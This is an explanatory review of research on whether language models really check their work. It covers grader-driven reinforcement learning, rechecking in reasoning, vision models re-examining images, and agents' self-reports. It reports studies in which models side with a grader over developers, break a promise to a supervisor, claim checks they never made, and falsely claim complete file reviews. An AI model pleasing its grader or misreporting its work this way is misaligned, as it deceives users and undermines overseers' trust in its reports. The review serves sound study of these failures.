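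Rewards can also make answers shorter. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) started with a 15-billion-parameter model that had learned from reasoning traces but had never had reinforcement learning. They rewarded right answers and penalized very long ones, but reduced the penalty for right answers to hard problems. Scores rose on tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, while answers became 30% to 50% shorter.

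### Learning to please the grader

A reward comes from a grader, usually a program or another model, and its scores can differ from what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to follow the grader when the grader and the developers' wishes conflict. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety testing organization Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training.

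Aiming for good work and aiming for a high score usually lead a model to behave in the same way. To separate these aims, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents in which the preferences were reversed. Then they gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

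The copies of an early version broke the promise 40% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. The effect of what the copies had learned about the grader grew from 16 percentage points early in the run to 78 late in the run.

As training went on, the models also sided more often with the grader against users or developers on harmless matters of programming style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. This trend held on average across 14 programming tests, though its strength varied between them. The models' choices changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

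Højmark and colleagues' result is relevant to checking, though they didn't test checking itself. A model may recheck its work because the answer matters or because a grader will score it, and these motives lead to different behavior when no grader is present or the grader can't recognize a careful answer. SCoRe, R1-Zero and the Countdown models learned from graders that had the correct answer, which is seldom available for the questions people ask. Written examples don't create an incentive to check only for a grader, but they also don't show the model which of its own answers are wrong.

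Reading the model's reasoning would reveal only some of these cases. In tests designed to bring out the behaviour, the two o3 versions acted to suit the grader in 39% to 42% of cases but mentioned the grader in their reasoning in only 30% to 32%.

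## When a model writes that it has checked, has it?

Suppose a model works out that a jacket on sale for £80 after a 20% discount originally cost £100, then writes, "Let me double-check: 20% off £100 is £80, which matches." That sentence contains the check, so a reader can follow it. If the model instead writes "I looked at the receipt again", it only reports a check, and a reader can't tell whether it happened. A model could learn to write both sentences from the same sort of example, so training on visible checking might teach it to check, or only to write as if it had.

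### Rechecks that keep the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what written rechecks achieve in mathematics. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Another model marked every line where a solution reached a candidate answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 marks they checked. The researchers treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection. They called a reflection confirmatory if it kept the same answer and corrective if it changed a wrong answer to a right one.

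More than 90% of the reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and usually under 2% corrected one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful rechecking is. If a solution gives £96, corrects it to £100 and then confirms £100 five times, rechecking has fixed the answer, but only one reflection in six counts as corrective. There is also nothing to correct when the first answer is right. When Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, the model used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing had therefore fixed, on balance, about a fifth of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong. The true share may be lower, since the detector could have stopped some solutions too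 early.

A check can also be useful when it confirms the answer. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has more reason to trust it, provided the second sum could have come out differently. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether rechecking helped the models judge which answers to trust.

It also doesn't count checks made before the first candidate answer. If a model notices and fixes a mistake before then, the benefit shows up as a better first answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* counted re-examination throughout the reasoning and found that it often made up about a third or more of all steps. Few of the rechecks that GPT-5 classified in that study corrected anything, so counting the earlier ones might not change the results much, but the classified rechecks came from only one small model.

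Both studies found more rechecking on MATH500 than on the much harder AIME problems, so models don't recheck most where they are most likely to be wrong. Other text in the prompt can also affect rechecking. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had models write 64 new ones. The new endings concluded the reasoning in 21% of cases with the basic prompt and 46% when a long passage was added to it. Words such as "wait" also became rarer with the added passage. The preceding reasoning was the same under both prompts, so mistakes in it can't explain the difference.

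### Training on more rechecks

Kang and colleagues then tested what a model learns from examples full of reflection. They fine-tuned two ordinary assistants, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on six sets of reasoning models' solutions. They cut the solutions off at the first candidate answer in one set, at the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the longest solutions covered about half as many questions as the set with the shortest.

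Models trained on the longest solutions were still the most accurate, scoring on average 4.05 points higher than models trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3, although the models trained on the longest solutions wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per solution.

That experiment gave the models little chance to learn correction. The solutions had to be right wherever the researchers cut them, so the extra reflections must mostly have repeated a right answer. A second experiment addressed this by varying the mix of two kinds of solution. For each of about 6,000 problems, the researchers found one solution in which a right candidate replaced a wrong one and another that only confirmed a right answer. "Repair rate" in the table is the chance that the candidate after a wrong one is right.

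| Problems with a corrective example | Llama accuracy | Llama repair rate | Qwen accuracy | Qwen repair rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 26.9% | 5.0% | 44.1% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 5.8% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 25.6% | 5.0% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 26.6% | 5.3% | 44.1% | 3.6% |

Corrective examples made no visible difference to either measure. The table only compares two kinds of reflection, though, because every mix was full of rechecks. Before this training, Llama scored 7.9% and Qwen 35.3%, so the solutions clearly taught them something. Kang and colleagues suggest that long reflections show a model several ways to reach the same answer, which would help it get new problems right the first time. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the experiments with retry data, where much of the benefit also seemed to come from avoiding mistakes.

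The researchers compared two models before and after reinforcement learning and found the same pattern. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the contribution of later reflections grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Looking at a picture again

When a model repeats a calculation, its text shows the steps, but the text can't show whether the model looked at a picture again. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether the second look happens. They had a model reason about an image, added "Wait, let me check the image again" to its reasoning, and at that moment replaced the image with a similar one that had a different right answer. A model that looked again should have noticed the change.

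The 15 open models tested usually hadn't checked when they wrote that they had. Across 800 pairs of images, the reasoning model Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8% normally and 34.1% after the swap. When a user's message asked it to look again, with all the old reasoning still in the conversation, it scored 85.4%. The model could therefore see the difference, much as the models in Tsui's tests could correct an error once it appeared in the user's message.

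Reasoning models did worse than ordinary assistants. The swap lowered the score of the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-32B by 17.9 points and that of the reasoning version by 48.3. The added phrase wasn't the cause, because the 235B reasoning model did about as badly (35.3%) when, where possible, the researchers made the swap at a point in the text at which the model had written such a phrase itself.

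Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token (here, each piece of the image) when it computes the next token. In one layer of the 235B model, attention to the image rose by 1.07, to 2.41, after the self-written phrase and by 2.21, to 2.85, after the user's request. The second rise was larger partly because it started from a lower level. In another layer, the levels reached were almost identical, at 1.20 and 1.21. So the model did attend to the image again to some extent, and the amount of attention can't be the whole explanation. Artificially doubling that attention in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model raised accuracy after the swap from 36.6% to 54.8%, well short of the normal 76.0%.

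Pictures don't change halfway through an ordinary conversation, so a model that relies on its notes about a picture will usually be right. If the notes are wrong, though, "let me check the image again" gives little assurance that the model will notice the error. The researchers couldn't run the test on closed models, which don't allow this kind of interference.

### Explanations learned from people

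A model can also describe its own work incorrectly even when its answer is right. Anthropic found a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in which it had traced the "known entity" features. Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Inside the model, one pathway estimates the sum while another works out that it ends in 5, and together they produce 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the standard method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

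Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn mental arithmetic without any such guide. If so, adding descriptions of checking to the training text may not teach a model to check. Written explanations of addition are plentiful, and the model still learned to explain one method and use another.

The mismatch was harmless here, since 95 is correct and the schoolbook method would also have produced it. More worryingly, when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the model. They could have missed it, because their method reveals only part of what a model computes. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps did match the internal ones. A written account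 can therefore be accurate or invented, depending on the question, and a reader can't tell which from the wording.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

Agents leave a record of their commands and the results, so researchers can compare what an agent wrote with the information it had. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs in which teams of agents answered questions or wrote programs. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on that evidence.

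Usually the agents never mentioned the evidence (41 runs), but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Checks were missing or incomplete in 44 runs and gave the wrong result in 44 runs, so more frequent checking would have addressed only part of the problem.

Noticing a problem didn't reliably help either. In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response completely removed the mistaken belief or other faulty information. A typical team changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, then ran into the same problem again.

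The 88% covers only failed runs, because those are all that Wang and colleagues studied. A run in which an agent saw the contradiction and recovered would not be in the sample, so the figure does not measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. About 16 of the runs ended after a content filter stopped the coordinating agent and the surrounding software printed an answer that no agent had written. The agents in those runs may have had less chance to respond.

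A language model, Claude, did the annotation, and the researchers have no figures on how often people would agree with it. Contradictory evidence is also easier to recognize when the reader already knows the run failed. As a partial check, the researchers compared the step where Claude placed the start of the error with the step that human annotators had called decisive. The two were within one step in 59% of the 88 runs that had such labels. This gives some support to Claude's timing, but it doesn't test its judgements about what counted as evidence.

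### Reports of work that an agent didn't do

Wang and colleagues also cite a finding that coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and that in 80% of those runs they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The finding comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve models on five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. All the files for a task fitted within what each model could read at once, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had decided what to review.

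The researchers relied on records of each run rather than the agent's own claims. They counted a file as opened only if at least one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's tool results. Reads by helper agents counted too. The researchers had also planted defects in the files and recorded which lines an agent had to read to find each one. The table covers all 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
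|---|---:|---:|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents explicitly claimed to have finished in more than half of the incomplete reviews. Including reports that didn't mention the gap, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was unfinished.

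The agents could recognize most of the defects when they read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence had fully appeared in their tool results and 1.8% of the rest. They missed defects mostly because they hadn't read those lines, which is easier to fix than a lack of knowledge. Making agents delegate part of the work to helpers increased the number of complete reviews, but it didn't make the agents more honest about the reviews they left incomplete. For the six models in that experiment, the agents didn't disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of those incomplete reviews.

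These rates shouldn't be applied to coding agents in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably bring out the behavior, and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. Another Claude model judged whether each report was misleading, though software determined which files the agent had opened.

*Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) found a lower rate. In 10 of 47 cases, an agent looking for security flaws claimed to have analyzed files that it had never inspected. In one case it reported analyzing all 34 files, although it had skipped the lowest-priority ones. But it never reported a vulnerability in a file it hadn't inspected, so a false claim to have checked everything doesn't mean that an agent invented the rest of its report.

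### Where the false reports come from

The problem is older than these agents. Smyth and colleagues point to a 2025 investigation by the research group Transluce, which found that a pre-release version of o3 claimed to have taken actions it hadn't. OpenAI traced o3's false claims to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, which fits o3's growing tendency to please its grader. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

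That may have helped with impossible tasks, but the GPT-5.6 models, which came later, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. A long review is tedious but possible, so an agent that has learned to admit when a task is impossible may not have learned to admit that it left a review unfinished.

Developers acknowledge the behavior in their own documents. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and warns in the one for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on helper agents' claims without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding work.

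Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. In one, a grader that sees only the final report can't tell a complete review from a false claim of one, and may even score the false claim higher than an honest admission. In the other, the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, so they never learned to keep the report accurate when the work took more effort. The omission hypothesis suggests a third possibility, that models seldom admit what they skipped because finished reports seldom list what their authors left unread. But the models did admit the gap in about a fifth of incomplete reviews, so they had learned how to write such an admission.

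Comparing the report with the full record would catch many of these claims, but a summary of the record may not be enough. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, had seven models judge agents' runs from detailed records and then from versions with some of the detail hidden. The judges lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts when a single higher-level action replaced several steps, 30.9% when a helper agent's work was hidden, and 20.3% when older history was cut. In some of these cases the judge reached a wrong verdict, and in others it could not reach one. Restoring the original details recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

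Developers can also directly train models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for doing this. A coding agent trained this way might tell its user which files it had skipped, but someone would still have to read those files.
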